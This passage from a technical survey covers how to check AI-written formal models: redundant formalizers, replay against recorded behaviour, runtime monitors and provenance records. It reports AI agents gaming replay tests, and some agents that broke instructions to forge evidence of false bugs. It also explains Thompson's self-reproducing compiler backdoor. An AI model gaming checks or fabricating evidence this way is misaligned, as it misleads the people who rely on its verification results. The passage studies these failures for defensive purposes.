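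The remedy also works only if someone has flagged the phrase. Encouragingly, all three tasks in which both formalizers agreed on a wrong version involved flagged phrases. But in the hardware study, the language models flagged between 73 and 95 percent of their requirements as ambiguous. So many flags give a reviewer little guidance, and writing an extra version of every flagged phrase could become expensive in a formal model with thousands of clauses.

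Shashank also ran an automated version of the protocol on 80 short programming requests from an existing benchmark, 60 of them deliberately made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. It exceeded a time or memory limit on 8 and reviewed the other 72, including 53 of the altered requests. It asked a question backed by a solver's result about 34 of those 53. Telling the same language model to ask questions before coding worked better. The model then asked about 56 of the 60 altered requests and only 1 of the 20 unaltered ones. For short requests, the main benefit of the protocol is that its questions come with evidence. A developer who only wants to find ambiguities can start by telling the model to ask questions before it codes.

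One author, Shashank, did all of this work and also chose the planted defects. Every formalizer was a Claude model, and Shashank wrote the reference versions with the help of a language model from the same family. If the formalizers and the reference shared a misreading, the study would have counted the error as correct. Shashank counted the decisions left to people but didn't measure how long they took.

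### Amazon's redundant translations

Amazon sells a service that uses redundant translation to check chatbots. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service turns a company's written policy into logic and checks answers against it. The abstract reports soundness above 99 percent. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues explain in detail what that figure measures.

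Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a refund is due. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into logic, using the vocabulary of the formalized policy. A solver compares the translations. By default, the checking service can approve the answer only if all three agree. If they differ, the service shows two of the translations and a situation that fits one but not the other.

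An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

A service that never approves anything would score 100 percent. The table shows the results for 1,689 decisions, made by running 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each.

| | One translation | Three translations, all agreeing |
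|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 27 | 10 |
| Correct approvals | 317 | 169 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Share of correct answers approved | 28.0% | 14.9% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |

Redundancy removed nearly two thirds of the wrong approvals, but also nearly half of the correct ones, so an approval became only slightly more reliable. An and colleagues say their customers mainly want to know how often a request will receive a wrong approval, and soundness is a sensible measure of that. For someone who has just received an approval, the relevant figure is in the last row, which shows that about 1 in 18 approvals is wrong.

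The three language models translate only the answer. The service translates the policy once, and all three translations rely on that formal policy. If it wrongly grants refunds to passengers who chose not to travel, three perfect translations of a wrong answer will agree and the service will approve the answer. An and colleagues offer tools for people to test and correct the formal policy, and in a small airline case study wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 after several hours of human work. But every later check uses the same formal policy, so a second, independent version of it might be more useful than a third translation of each answer.

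### A compiler that vouches for itself

Computer scientists met a similar problem with compilers, the programs that turn source code into the binary files that computers run. A C compiler is usually written in C, so people use an existing compiler to build the next one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to exploit this. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but rebuilding the compiler from it with the altered compiler would produce the backdoor again.

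*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a remedy that uses a second compiler, preferably an unrelated one. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, producing a new compiler that should behave like the suspect one, though its binary will usually differ. The new compiler then compiles the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final binary should match the suspect compiler's bit for bit.

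The second compiler can be slow and even contain its own backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't have the same effect on this source code. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler called tcc, using the much larger gcc as the second compiler.

Independent formalizers borrow this idea, but their comparison is much weaker. The definition of the programming language largely fixes what the source code means, so both of Wheeler's compilers must give it the same meaning, and the final files can be compared exactly. No standard defines what every sentence in a valve manual means, so two honest formalizers can write different models, and matching models can both be wrong.

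Wheeler's method also shows only that the binary file matches the source code, which may contain errors. That is enough for Wheeler's purpose, because programmers can read the source and look for errors. For a world model, the equivalent method would show only that the formal model matches the manual, and the manual can't establish how the valve behaves.

### What agreement is worth

Disagreement between versions is strong evidence of a problem, even if the formalizers have a lot in common. If a requirement has one intended meaning and two versions differ in meaning, at least one of them is wrong. If the requirement has no single intended meaning, its author needs to know that.

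Agreement is less reliable on harder clauses, where people most need help. Suppose two wrong versions of a clause have the same meaning 6 percent of the time, roughly the rate that Dai and colleagues found across two formal languages on their harder problems. If each formalizer independently gets an easy clause right 90 percent of the time, fewer than 1 in 1,000 matching pairs will be wrong. If each gets a hard clause right only 10 percent of the time, about 83 percent of matching pairs will be wrong.

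Even an exact match can be weak evidence of correctness if the writers have enough in common. Thompson recalls that he and Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix together, once both wrote the same 20-line program by accident. The two versions matched character for character, so any mistake in one would also have been in the other.

Formalizers who share only a source can also agree on a mistake. Suppose that the tank's valve takes 3 minutes to close, but its data sheet describes an older valve that took 1 minute. An engineer gives the sheet to a language model and to a colleague, who work separately and use different formal languages. Both correctly copy "1 minute" from the sheet. The solver finds their versions equivalent and the verifier proves that the level stays below 95 litres, but the real tank can still overflow. More formalizers working from the same sheet would also write 1 minute. If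 one of them had instead used a maintenance log that recorded 3 minutes, or had timed the valve, the versions would have disagreed.

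## Testing a formal model against evidence its author did not produce

A test of a formal model can be as small as one query to the verifier or as large as years of observing the real system. A test can generally find more kinds of mistake when more of its evidence comes from sources other than the model's author.

### Checks on the formal text

The checks that take the least work need only the formal text, a verifier and some idea of what the answer should be. A vacuity check uses the verifier to search for a run of the formal model in which a rule's condition arises. For the tank whose formal model has the valve closing within 1 minute instead of 3, the verifier finds no such run for the alarm rule, because the level never gets high enough to trigger it. An engineer might wonder why anyone installed an alarm that can't go off, and recheck the closing time. But the engineer could also take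 the result as a sign of a good safety margin.

*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) reports an extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a formal model of a spinlock, which makes one thread of a program wait while another uses shared data. The formal model rejected every action, so it never left its initial state. It still passed all three safety properties, because that state violated none of them. Counting the reachable states exposed the fault, since this formal model had only one and those from three stronger language models each had seven.

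To check consistency, an engineer gives a solver all the assumptions and asks for any situation that satisfies them. Suppose a formal model assumes that at least 4 litres a minute flow into a tank while the valve is open, that the valve stays open for at least 3 minutes once it opens, and that the level rises by at most 10 litres each time. These assumptions conflict whenever the valve opens, because 3 minutes at 4 litres a minute is 12 litres. But the solver will report that they are consistent, and its example will be a tank whose valve never opens. To find the contradiction, the engineer has to ask for a situation in which the valve opens.

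A formal model can be consistent and still contain false assumptions. For example, the assumption that the tank's valve closes within 1 minute contradicts nothing else in the tank's model, but the real valve may be slower. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends checking AI-written specifications against observed behaviour as well as for consistency.

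In mutation testing, an engineer deliberately alters the system and checks that the proof fails. If the engineer raises the tank controller's threshold from 75 to 85 litres, the formal model allows levels of nearly 105, and the proof that the level stays below 100 should fail. If the engineer disconnects the alarm and every proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't effectively cover the alarm.

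Dubray altered a correct spinlock so that releasing it had no effect, and this version also passed all three safety properties. The properties ruled out bad states, such as two threads holding the lock at once, and a lock that one thread holds forever never enters such a state. Dubray then added a test to check that a held lock can become free within a limited number of steps, and the altered version failed it.

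Mutation testing covers only the kinds of fault that someone thinks to plant. *MASTA* (2026) reports that its AI system, which writes formal models of security protocols, detected every vulnerability planted in ten protocols. The system could detect a smaller share of the vulnerabilities that nobody thought to plant.

An engineer can also alter the assumptions, which comes closest to finding the tank's error. With the threshold at 75 litres, the proof succeeds for valve closing times up to 1.5 minutes and fails for anything longer. This shows that the certificate depends on the closing time, with little room for error. It doesn't reveal the real closing time, but it gives the engineer a good reason to time the valve.

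### Known cases and surprising consequences

A known case is a situation whose real outcome someone has recorded. Suppose the operator noted in the log that the valve was still open 2 minutes after an order to close. The engineer uses the verifier to check whether the formal model allows this. It doesn't, so either the formal model or the log is wrong.

One such case can refute an assumption, but no number of agreeing cases can prove it. Donaldson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's similar remark about software, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The choice of cases also matters. If the log recorded only that the level reached 94 litres on a day of low water pressure, that record would be consistent with the formal model, even though the valve had taken 3 minutes to close. Cases that people write to break a formal statement, like those in Verus-SpecGym,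 find more errors than typical cases.

Experts who can't read formal text can still judge its consequences. An engineer might use the verifier to calculate how much water can enter after the order to close. If the result is at most 10 litres, an operator who has often watched the level climb by 20 or 30 litres would object immediately. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification in much the same way, by proving that it had an absurd consequence.

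Experts may also know things that nobody has written down. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes how AI agents built a formal model of the payment software in Dubray's restaurant and used it to find and fix faults. A draft of the fix issued some refunds automatically. Dubray rejected this for a reason that the formal model could not have revealed. The software had no separate permission for refunds, so the change would have let every employee issue them.

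If the language model that wrote the formal model also chooses which consequences to show the expert, it may leave out the closing time because it does not flag that value as doubtful. A program could instead list the highest and lowest possible value of every quantity, but for a large formal model the list would be too long for an expert to read carefully.

### Replaying recorded behaviour

Engineers can also compare a formal model with the running system. They add logging statements to the system's code, run it, and split the log into steps, each made up of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. For each step, a separate tool puts the formal model into the state before the action, applies the action, and compares the result with the logged state. The tool then lists the steps that the model can't reproduce.

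In the tank example, one recorded step might start 1 minute after the order with the valve open and end a minute later with it still open. The formal model doesn't allow this step, so the replay would expose the model's wrong closing time.

Replay tests whether $B(S) \subseteq B(M)$, the inclusion that fails in the tank example, but only for recorded behaviour. The 28 steps in Dubray's spinlock recordings covered 8 of the 18 possible combinations of state and action. None showed a thread waiting for a lock that another thread holds, which is the situation spinlocks exist to handle.

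A formal model that allows too much can also pass. Dubray wrote one in which a thread that acquires the lock may hand it to any thread. It passed all 28 steps when the test required only that the model allow the recorded result, but only 11 when the model had to rule out every other result. For a safety proof, allowing too much is less dangerous than allowing too little. The stricter test also doesn't suit systems in which several outcomes are possible.

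### Textbook protocols in place of the code

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to measure how well language models describe real software. Its eleven systems range from a spinlock of about 200 lines to the part of the coordination service ZooKeeper that elects a leader. A language model reads the code and writes a formal model in TLA+, a language for describing systems with many parts running at once. The benchmark tests whether the formal model has valid syntax, runs without errors, reproduces recorded behaviour and satisfies properties that experts wrote.

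In 2025, the four language models tested had conformance scores of 80 to 100 percent on the replay test for the spinlock. They did much worse on Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines and uses a protocol called Raft to make them agree. Only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a formal model of Etcd's Raft code that could be replayed, and its conformance score was 8 percent.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* describes the team's 2026 rerun of the benchmark on newer language models. Syntax scores were now close to 100 percent, but conformance averaged about 46 percent and the score for expert-written properties about 41 percent. The team had noticed the main cause of the low scores months earlier, when it asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd's code. Claude produced a polished text that was essentially the formal model from the appendix of the original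 Raft paper and contained very little about Etcd.

During leader election, each ZooKeeper server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet's formal model kept the older votes too, as many textbook models do. When the formal model later checked whether a candidate had a majority, it could therefore count votes that the real system had already discarded.

This is a serious source of laundered errors because the textbook version is usually correct. A proof about textbook Raft may be valid, and an expert who reads the formal model may recognise it and approve, but neither the proof nor the approval shows that etcd's code follows the textbook.

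The averages may not apply to other kinds of software. A blog review, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), points out that most of the benchmark's distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election. Language models have seen many published formal models of such protocols and could recite from them. They might recite less when describing an ordinary company's software, but they would also have fewer examples to guide them.

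### Correcting the formal model from recordings

Unlike an ordinary error message, a failed replay shows the language model what the real system did. Dubray gave four language models the steps they had got wrong and asked each for one repair. The table shows the results for the spinlock and for Etcd's version of Raft.

| Language model | Spinlock steps reproduced (of 28) | After repair | Raft formal models passing every test (of 5) | After repair |
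|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 28 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the spinlock steps change nothing, so Haiku's formal model got those 6 right by doing nothing. Sonnet's result was partly bad luck, since Sonnet repaired all 28 steps in two other runs.

The spinlock failures came mostly from the elaborate format Dubray required. When Dubray asked for a plain function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, all four language models reproduced every step. The Raft tests already used this simpler format, so the failures there had more to do with understanding the code. Most of them involved the rule for when a machine may grant its vote.

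Repairs can also break what was correct. Three of Sonnet's five Raft repairs broke large parts of the formal model that had been right, and one of them cut the number of recorded steps the model passed from 95 of 97 to 59. A pipeline that retested only the steps it had sent back for repair could have counted these repairs as improvements.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole process. AI agents read the code, write the formal model and the properties it should satisfy, add the recording statements, and repair the formal model until it reproduces the recordings. The verifier then looks for violations of the properties, and the agents try to trigger each violation in the real code.

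Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with simpler uses of the same language model on five systems. People wrote the properties for this test.

| Method | Recorded behaviour reproduced | Properties satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 70% | 84% |
| Opus 4.8 with standard TLA+ tools | 75% | 82% |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 17% |

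The standard tools, which check syntax and run the verifier, barely helped the agents. The agents did much better when they could also compare their work with the running code. Across 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, at a median cost of $57 per system, and it had to repair its own formal model for each system.

An agent can also cheat on the replay test by fitting the formal model to the recordings. When working on a model of Kudu, another system that uses Raft, an agent got a recording to replay by letting each machine in the model always overwrite the end of its log with whatever entries arrived. This change meant that a delayed message could delete entries the machines had already agreed on. Specula caught the error because it also checks each repaired formal model against the protocol's basic rules.

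That second check can hide a bug in the real code. If the code breaks a rule, an agent may wrongly conclude that the formal model is at fault and change it until the bug no longer appears in it. Cheng and colleagues expect replay to reject such a change. But replay can do so only if a recording contains the buggy behaviour, and Specula is designed to find bugs that rarely occur in ordinary runs.

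Formal models that had passed replay still contained mistakes. When the agents tried to reproduce violations in the real code, 47.5 percent of the violations were real bugs and 48.8 percent came from faults in the formal model or the properties, which the agents then repaired.

Reproducing each bug protects Specula's users from most of these mistakes, because a false alarm can't be reproduced in the real code. A safety certificate has no equivalent check, because a successful proof leaves no violation to reproduce. Specula's record is therefore much better evidence that AI can find bugs with formal models than that AI-written formal models are good enough to certify safety.

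Evidence from a running system also loses its value if the AI controls the experiment. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage. For six of them, the agent broke its instructions and put the running system into an illegal state to make the bug appear real. Cheng and colleagues saw no such cheating with Opus 4.8.

### When a simulator shares the mistake

The source of the recordings matters. Dubray's restaurant software sends card payments through a company called Finix. Dubray recorded the real software's behaviour while running it against a simulator of Finix. The simulator came from the same author and the same family of language models as the software. A reference formal model reproduced all 101 recorded steps.

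Dubray then sent a duplicate payment request to Finix's own test server. The server refused it, as expected, and identified the original payment in a link and in the text of the error message. The restaurant's software looked for this information in a separate field. The simulator had always supplied that field, but the real reply didn't contain it, so the code for recovering from duplicate requests could never run as intended.

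One request to Finix's test server revealed this. More recordings from the simulator would not have, because the simulator contained the same misunderstanding as the software. The test server may differ from the one that handles real payments, but it and the restaurant's software had different authors.

The same applies to a simulated tank. If the language model that misread the valve manual also writes the simulator, the simulated valve will close within 1 minute and every recording will match the formal model.

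### Monitoring with a backup controller

Testing before use can't cover everything, so engineers can continue the comparison while the system runs. A monitor compares live measurements with the formal model's predictions. If they differ by more than an agreed margin, the monitor raises an alarm and hands control to a simpler backup. Zheng and colleagues recommend a version called the Simplex architecture, in which the main controller may use machine learning but engineers have verified the backup.

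Suppose the tank's valve has a sensor that reports whether it is open. The formal model predicts that the valve will be closed 1 minute after the order to close, but the sensor reports that it is still open, so the monitor detects the error the first time the valve closes. If the water pressure is low that day, the engineers learn about the mistake without an overflow. A monitor that only checked whether the level was below 100 would have raised no alarm.

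Full pressure leaves less time. The level may be almost 85 litres when the controller gives the order and almost 95 when the monitor raises the alarm. The valve stays open for up to 2 more minutes, so the tank could overflow within about 30 seconds. Whether it does depends on what the backup can do.

| What the backup does at the alarm | Level stays below |
|---|---|
| Repeats the order to close the valve | 115 litres |
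| Opens a drain that removes 5 litres a minute | 105 litres |
| Shuts a second inlet valve within 15 seconds | 97.5 litres |
| Opens a drain that removes 10 litres a minute | 95 litres |

The choice of sensor also matters. A monitor that read only the water level, once a minute, would have no clear sign of trouble until 2 minutes after the order, when the level was higher than it had been a minute earlier. By then the level could have reached nearly 105 litres.

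A monitor based on a faulty formal model can still detect the fault as long as it measures the quantity in question, as the valve sensor does here. If it instead calculated the valve's position from the time since the order, it would report a closed valve after 1 minute regardless of the valve's actual position.

The backup may also rely on the faulty formal model. For example, the backup might only close the main valve. Engineers could prove that this keeps the tank safe if the backup gives the order before the level reaches 90 litres, because at most 10 more litres will enter. But if that proof uses the wrong 1-minute closing time, the real level could approach 120 litres. Verifying the backup adds little protection if the proof depends on the same wrong number as the main controller's certificate. An overflow pipe avoids this problem.

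Rare events are harder to monitor for. If the valve sticks once in every 1,000 closings, there is about a 90 percent chance that it will not stick in 100 closings. The problem may then first appear during a real emergency. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by causing the event under safe conditions, such as by jamming the valve while the tank is nearly empty, but they cannot do this for every combination of failures in a national power grid.

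Some harm also can't be undone once the monitor detects it. In Dubray's payment software, the final version of the fix flags mistaken charges so that a person can refund them. But if the world model for a DNA-making machine leaves out one way to cause harm, the first observation that contradicts the model might be a sick patient. A backup controller can stop the machine from making more of the sequence, but it can't recall DNA that has already left the facility.

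## Tracing each assumption to its source

Suppose the formal model assumes that the tank's valve closes within 1 minute of the order, and a sensor shows it still open after 2 minutes. The engineers now know the model is wrong, but they still have to find out where the 1-minute figure came from and which other guarantees depend on it. In a large model that could take days, unless someone kept provenance records showing where each assumption came from, who or what wrote it, and what depends on it.

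### A record for the valve

A record for the closing time might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The valve is fully closed at most 1 minute after the order |
| Source passage | "The control unit responds to an order within 1 minute." |
| Location | Valve manual, second edition, page 14, with a hash of the file |
| Formalizer | Name and exact version of the language model, date, saved session |
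| Transformations | Took the number from the sentence and applied it to the valve |
| Range of validity | This type of valve, at water pressures up to 6 bar |
| Reviewer | None so far |
| Used by | Proof that the level stays below 95 litres, proof for the backup controller, report to the owner |

The hash is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches.

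The mistake is easy to see in this record because the quoted sentence is about the control unit and the assumption is about the valve. Someone who reads only the formal model sees "1 minute" and has nothing to compare it with.

The range of validity matters because it is easy to write a formula that leaves out the conditions stated in its source. If the manual gives closing times for pressures up to 6 bar and the formal model doesn't mention pressure, the verifier will apply the same closing times at 8 bar.

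Ordinary software should fill in the date, the hash and the version of the language model, since a language model can get these wrong. The entry on transformations is the least reliable, because a formalizer that misread the manual may write "copied from the manual". In *EconCSLib* (2026), a system for translating economics papers into Lean, the AI agent that writes the formalization also generates the material people use to check it. This saves work, but the agent could make the same mistake in both places.

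### Which guarantees survive

A guarantee can survive the loss of an assumption if there is another way to prove it. Suppose the tank also has an overflow pipe, and the formal model contains three assumptions:

- $A_1$: at most 10 litres a minute flow into the tank.
- $A_2$: the valve closes at most 1 minute after the order.
- $A_3$: an overflow pipe at 98 litres can carry away 10 litres a minute.

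Let $G$ be the guarantee that the level never exceeds 100 litres. One proof uses $A_1$ and $A_2$ to show that the level stays below 95. Another uses $A_1$ and $A_3$, since water can't rise past the pipe if it leaves as fast as it enters. The smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to prove $G$ form its label:

$$L(G) = \{\{A_1, A_2\},\ \{A_1, A_3\}\}$$

When the engineers find out that the valve is slow, they withdraw $A_2$ and delete every set that contains it. The set $\{A_1, A_3\}$ remains, so $G$ still has a proof. If they withdraw $A_1$ instead, no set remains and $G$ has no recorded proof, though the tank may still be safe. The stronger guarantee that the level stays below 95 litres has only the set $\{A_1, A_2\}$, so withdrawing $A_2$ leaves it without a recorded proof.

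The method comes from *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986). A TMS, or truth maintenance system, is a program that tracks which conclusions follow from which assumptions. When a new step derives a conclusion from several statements, de Kleer's program takes one set of assumptions from each statement's label and merges them, doing this for every possible combination. It then deletes any merged set that contains a smaller one or a known contradiction.

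In one of de Kleer's examples, $x + y = 1$ follows from $\{A,B\}$ or $\{B,C,D\}$, and $x = 1$ follows from $\{A,C\}$ or $\{D,E\}$. Together the two equations give $y = 0$. Merging each set for the first equation with each set for the second gives four candidates: $\{A,B,C\}$, $\{A,B,D,E\}$, $\{A,B,C,D\}$ and $\{B,C,D,E\}$. The program drops $\{A,B,C,D\}$ because $\{A,B,C\}$ is enough. It also drops $\{A,B,D,E\}$ because $A$, $B$ and $E$ are known to contradict each other. That leaves $\{A,B,C\}$ and $\{B,C,D,E\}$ as the label of $y = 0$.

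Deleting contradictory sets also helps with the problem that anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. If a proof of safety relies on both "closing takes at most 1 minute" and "closing takes 3 minutes", the program deletes the proof's set of assumptions from the label as soon as the conflict is recorded, but a solver or a person has to find the conflict first.

Engineers can also use labels before anything goes wrong. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists efficient what-if analysis among their advantages. A program could withdraw each assumption in turn and count the guarantees that no longer hold, and the engineers could then test the most important assumptions first. For a tank without an overflow pipe, the closing time would be among the first assumptions to test.

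Labels can become very large, because $n$ assumptions have $2^n$ subsets. De Kleer considers the method practical even for 1,000 assumptions, since most subsets never come up. But if a guarantee needs 20 facts, and each fact follows from either of two separate assumptions, the label has $2^{20}$ sets, or more than a million. It is then better to calculate only what still holds after a particular withdrawal. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which tracks the claims made in a conversation, does this by searching a graph of dependencies. The search takes time proportional to the size of the records and doesn't use a language model.

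Language models can be bad at this task. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In some cases the same candidate had both, so the right choice stayed the same after the researchers withdrew the priority. The models had all answered correctly at first, but after the withdrawal they were right only 46.7 percent of the time in these cases, compared with 93.1 percent when the answer should have changed. Brief written reasoning raised accuracy in the unchanged cases from 46.7 to 74.5 percent.

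*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) reports the opposite failure in three language models that had to suspend planned actions when the evidence or permission for them disappeared. The models suspended at most 6 percent of the actions they should have. All three were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the best current models would probably do much better. But there is little reason to use any language model for this task, because a short program can use the recorded dependencies to calculate exactly which actions to suspend.

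The calculation is only as reliable as the recorded dependencies. If nobody had written the proof that uses the overflow pipe, withdrawing $A_2$ would have seemed to remove $G$, and the engineers would have done unnecessary work. An unrecorded assumption in a proof is more dangerous, because the guarantee then appears to survive the loss of that assumption when it shouldn't.

### Two formal models with one source

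The same graph can show that two formal models are less independent than they look. In an earlier example, an engineer and a language model worked separately but copied the 1-minute closing time from the same outdated data sheet. Let $D$ be the assumption that the data sheet is right, and let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the assumptions that the engineer and the language model each copied it correctly. The closing time then has the label

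$$\{\{D, T_1\},\ \{D, T_2\}\}$$

Both sets contain $D$. The second copy protects against a copying mistake, but not against a mistake in the data sheet. A program can find every such weak point by listing the assumptions that appear in all of a label's sets.

This works only if the graph has a single entry for the data sheet. De Kleer calls it crucial that identical data share one entry. If the engineer cites "valve data sheet, 2019" and the language model cites a file called "valve_spec_final", the program may treat them as two sources, and the closing time will appear to have independent support. Comparing hashes will reveal identical files, but not a scan of the same page or a handbook whose author retyped the number. Someone has to find out where the handbook got the number and record that source.

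Abouzahra's benchmark includes cases in which several reports are copies of one original, so their agreement "adds nothing", and if the original is rejected, the copies must be too. The benchmark gives the language models the links between copies, so it doesn't test the harder problem of finding such links among real documents.

Engineers can treat a shared author like a shared source. De Kleer attaches an extra assumption to a step of reasoning so that the step is easy to withdraw. A company could attach the assumption "this version of the language model translates correctly" to every clause that version wrote. If someone later finds that the version tends to confuse response times with closing times, withdrawing this one assumption would produce a list of the guarantees to recheck. Two language models from different developers would have separate assumptions, even if they tend to make the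 same mistakes.

### What Lean lists and what it leaves out

Lean already has part of such a system, a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. An ordinary proof relies on at most three standard axioms. If a formalizer declares "the valve closes within 1 minute" as an additional axiom, the command will list it for every theorem that depends on it.

But the formalizer can also make the closing time a condition of the theorem: "if the valve closes within 1 minute, then the level stays below 95 litres". The command doesn't list such conditions. The Zulip Chat Archive (2022), which preserves discussions among Lean users, has a small example in which a theorem assumes that 1 equals 2 and concludes that 3 equals 4. Lean accepts the proof and reports that it uses no axioms.

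A Lean theorem can take unproved assumptions as hypotheses. These appear in the theorem's statement, where people can read them, so this isn't a fault in Lean. But "uses only the standard axioms" is easy to mistake for "assumes nothing else". *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a mathematics paper written largely by AI agents, has a Lean proof that uses only the standard axioms. The paper explains that some of the formal results take theorems from other papers as hypotheses. Someone who looked only at the list of axioms would miss these hypotheses.

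The closing time could also be part of a definition, which the command doesn't list either. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that finds the definitions that can change what a theorem means. It collects the definitions used in the theorem's statement, then the definitions those rely on, and so on. It skips the proofs of theorems because Lean has already checked them. For one theorem about Brownian motion (the random movement of particles), this reduced the number of items to review from 227 to 14.

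In the six projects Yanahama and Sannai tested, the average reduction in items to review ranged from 27 to 99 percent. It was smallest for a cryptography project that consisted largely of definitions. A world model also consists mostly of definitions and numbers, so its reduction would probably be closer to 27 percent. Yanahama and Sannai counted items and didn't measure how long people took to review them.

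### Checking quotations

A language model that fills in a provenance record may invent the source passage. The Formal Context Protocol guards against this by attaching to each requirement a word-for-word quotation from the original request. An ordinary program searches the request for the quotation to find its line numbers, and repeats the search every time it loads the file. The search fails if the language model made up the quotation or if someone has since removed it from the request.

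A language model can attach a real quotation to the wrong formula, so Shashank's conclusion that "provenance cannot be fabricated" is true only of the quotation itself. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that wrote two formal assertions for two requirements but swapped the requirements they were linked to. The search would have missed this error because both quotations would have passed.

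Citations that exist but don't support the claim may be common. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) asked language models to answer questions about a text and then give the line numbers of the sentences supporting their answers. It counted a citation as verifiable if the same model gave the same answer when it saw only the cited sentences. Roughly half of the citations failed, and checking only that the cited lines exist would not have caught them.

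A similar test could work for formal models if a second formalizer wrote its own version of the clause from the quoted passage alone. Given the sentence about the control unit, it might well write a response time for the control unit, and comparing the two versions would expose the mistake. The test would miss the mistake if the second formalizer misread the sentence in the same way as the first.

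An exact quotation can still mislead if it is too short. For example, "closes within 1 minute" is an exact quotation from "At full pressure, the valve never closes within 1 minute", but reverses its meaning. Storing the whole sentence and the ones around it makes such errors easier to notice. The documents must also be genuine. If an AI agent can add files to the archive, it can write its own source and quote it exactly, so people should control which documents the archive accepts.

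### Starting from the source

All of these checks trace the formal text back to its source. Tracing from the source to the formal text can also reveal passages that the formalizer left out. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematics papers with a system called LeanTrail. For each definition or theorem in a paper, a program finds the 20 most similar items in the Lean files. A language model judges whether any of them has the same meaning, and another program checks whether its proof is complete. The language model isn't shown the result of the proof check, so a finished proof can't influence its judgment of the meaning.

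One paper required a single constant that works in every case, but the Lean theorem allowed the constant to change from case to case. LeanTrail correctly labelled this a partial match. On 98 items from three projects, it assigned the right status about 92 percent of the time with either of two language models. It was especially good at finding omissions. In every run, it misjudged at most one item when deciding whether the item was missing from both the Lean files and the project's written plan.

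LeanTrail made different kinds of mistakes with the two language models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 18 percent of the items it reported as fully formalized were not. Every such report was correct with GPT-6 Sol, but LeanTrail recognized only about half of the fully formalized items. There were only seven such items, so these rates are rough.

*AutoAssumption* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for AI agents that prove things about program code. Everything in the Lean file must correspond to a definition in a separate document, and every definition must copy a named part of the code. If a definition paraphrases a research paper instead, or if part of the program's logic has no definition, the Lean proof no longer shows anything about the code. Claude made this mistake when it described the textbook version of Raft instead of Etcd's code. Once the Lean file compiles and the agent has checked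 what the main theorem depends on, it adds a hash of the file to the provenance record. It then submits the file for verification and fixes any errors, for up to five rounds.

These results show that tracing can find missing items and reduce the amount of material to review. None of the tests measured whether tracing leads to fewer false guarantees, the benefit that matters most for error laundering.

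### Source sentences for 900,000 biological statements

INDRA, the largest system of this kind described here, reads biology papers and turns their findings into statements such as "protein A binds protein B". It can then assemble these statements into models that a computer can run, as *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly* explains. In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) ran six reading programs, all older than today's best language models, on 567,507 articles. The programs' output, combined with existing databases, produced about 900,000 distinct statements.

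INDRA keeps the source sentence and the publication for each statement it finds in an article. It also gives every statement a belief score, an estimate of the probability that the statement is correct. For a statement that one reading program found in $k$ sentences, the default estimate of the probability of error is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = e_{\text{syst}} + (1 - e_{\text{syst}})\,e_{\text{rand}}^{\,k}$$

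Here $e_{\text{rand}}$ is the rate of random errors, which additional supporting sentences can correct, and $e_{\text{syst}}$ is the rate of systematic errors, which the program repeats every time. If $e_{\text{syst}}$ is 5 percent and $e_{\text{rand}}$ is 30 percent, a statement with one supporting sentence has about a 34 percent chance of being wrong. With three sentences the chance falls to about 8 percent, but no number of sentences can bring it below 5 percent.

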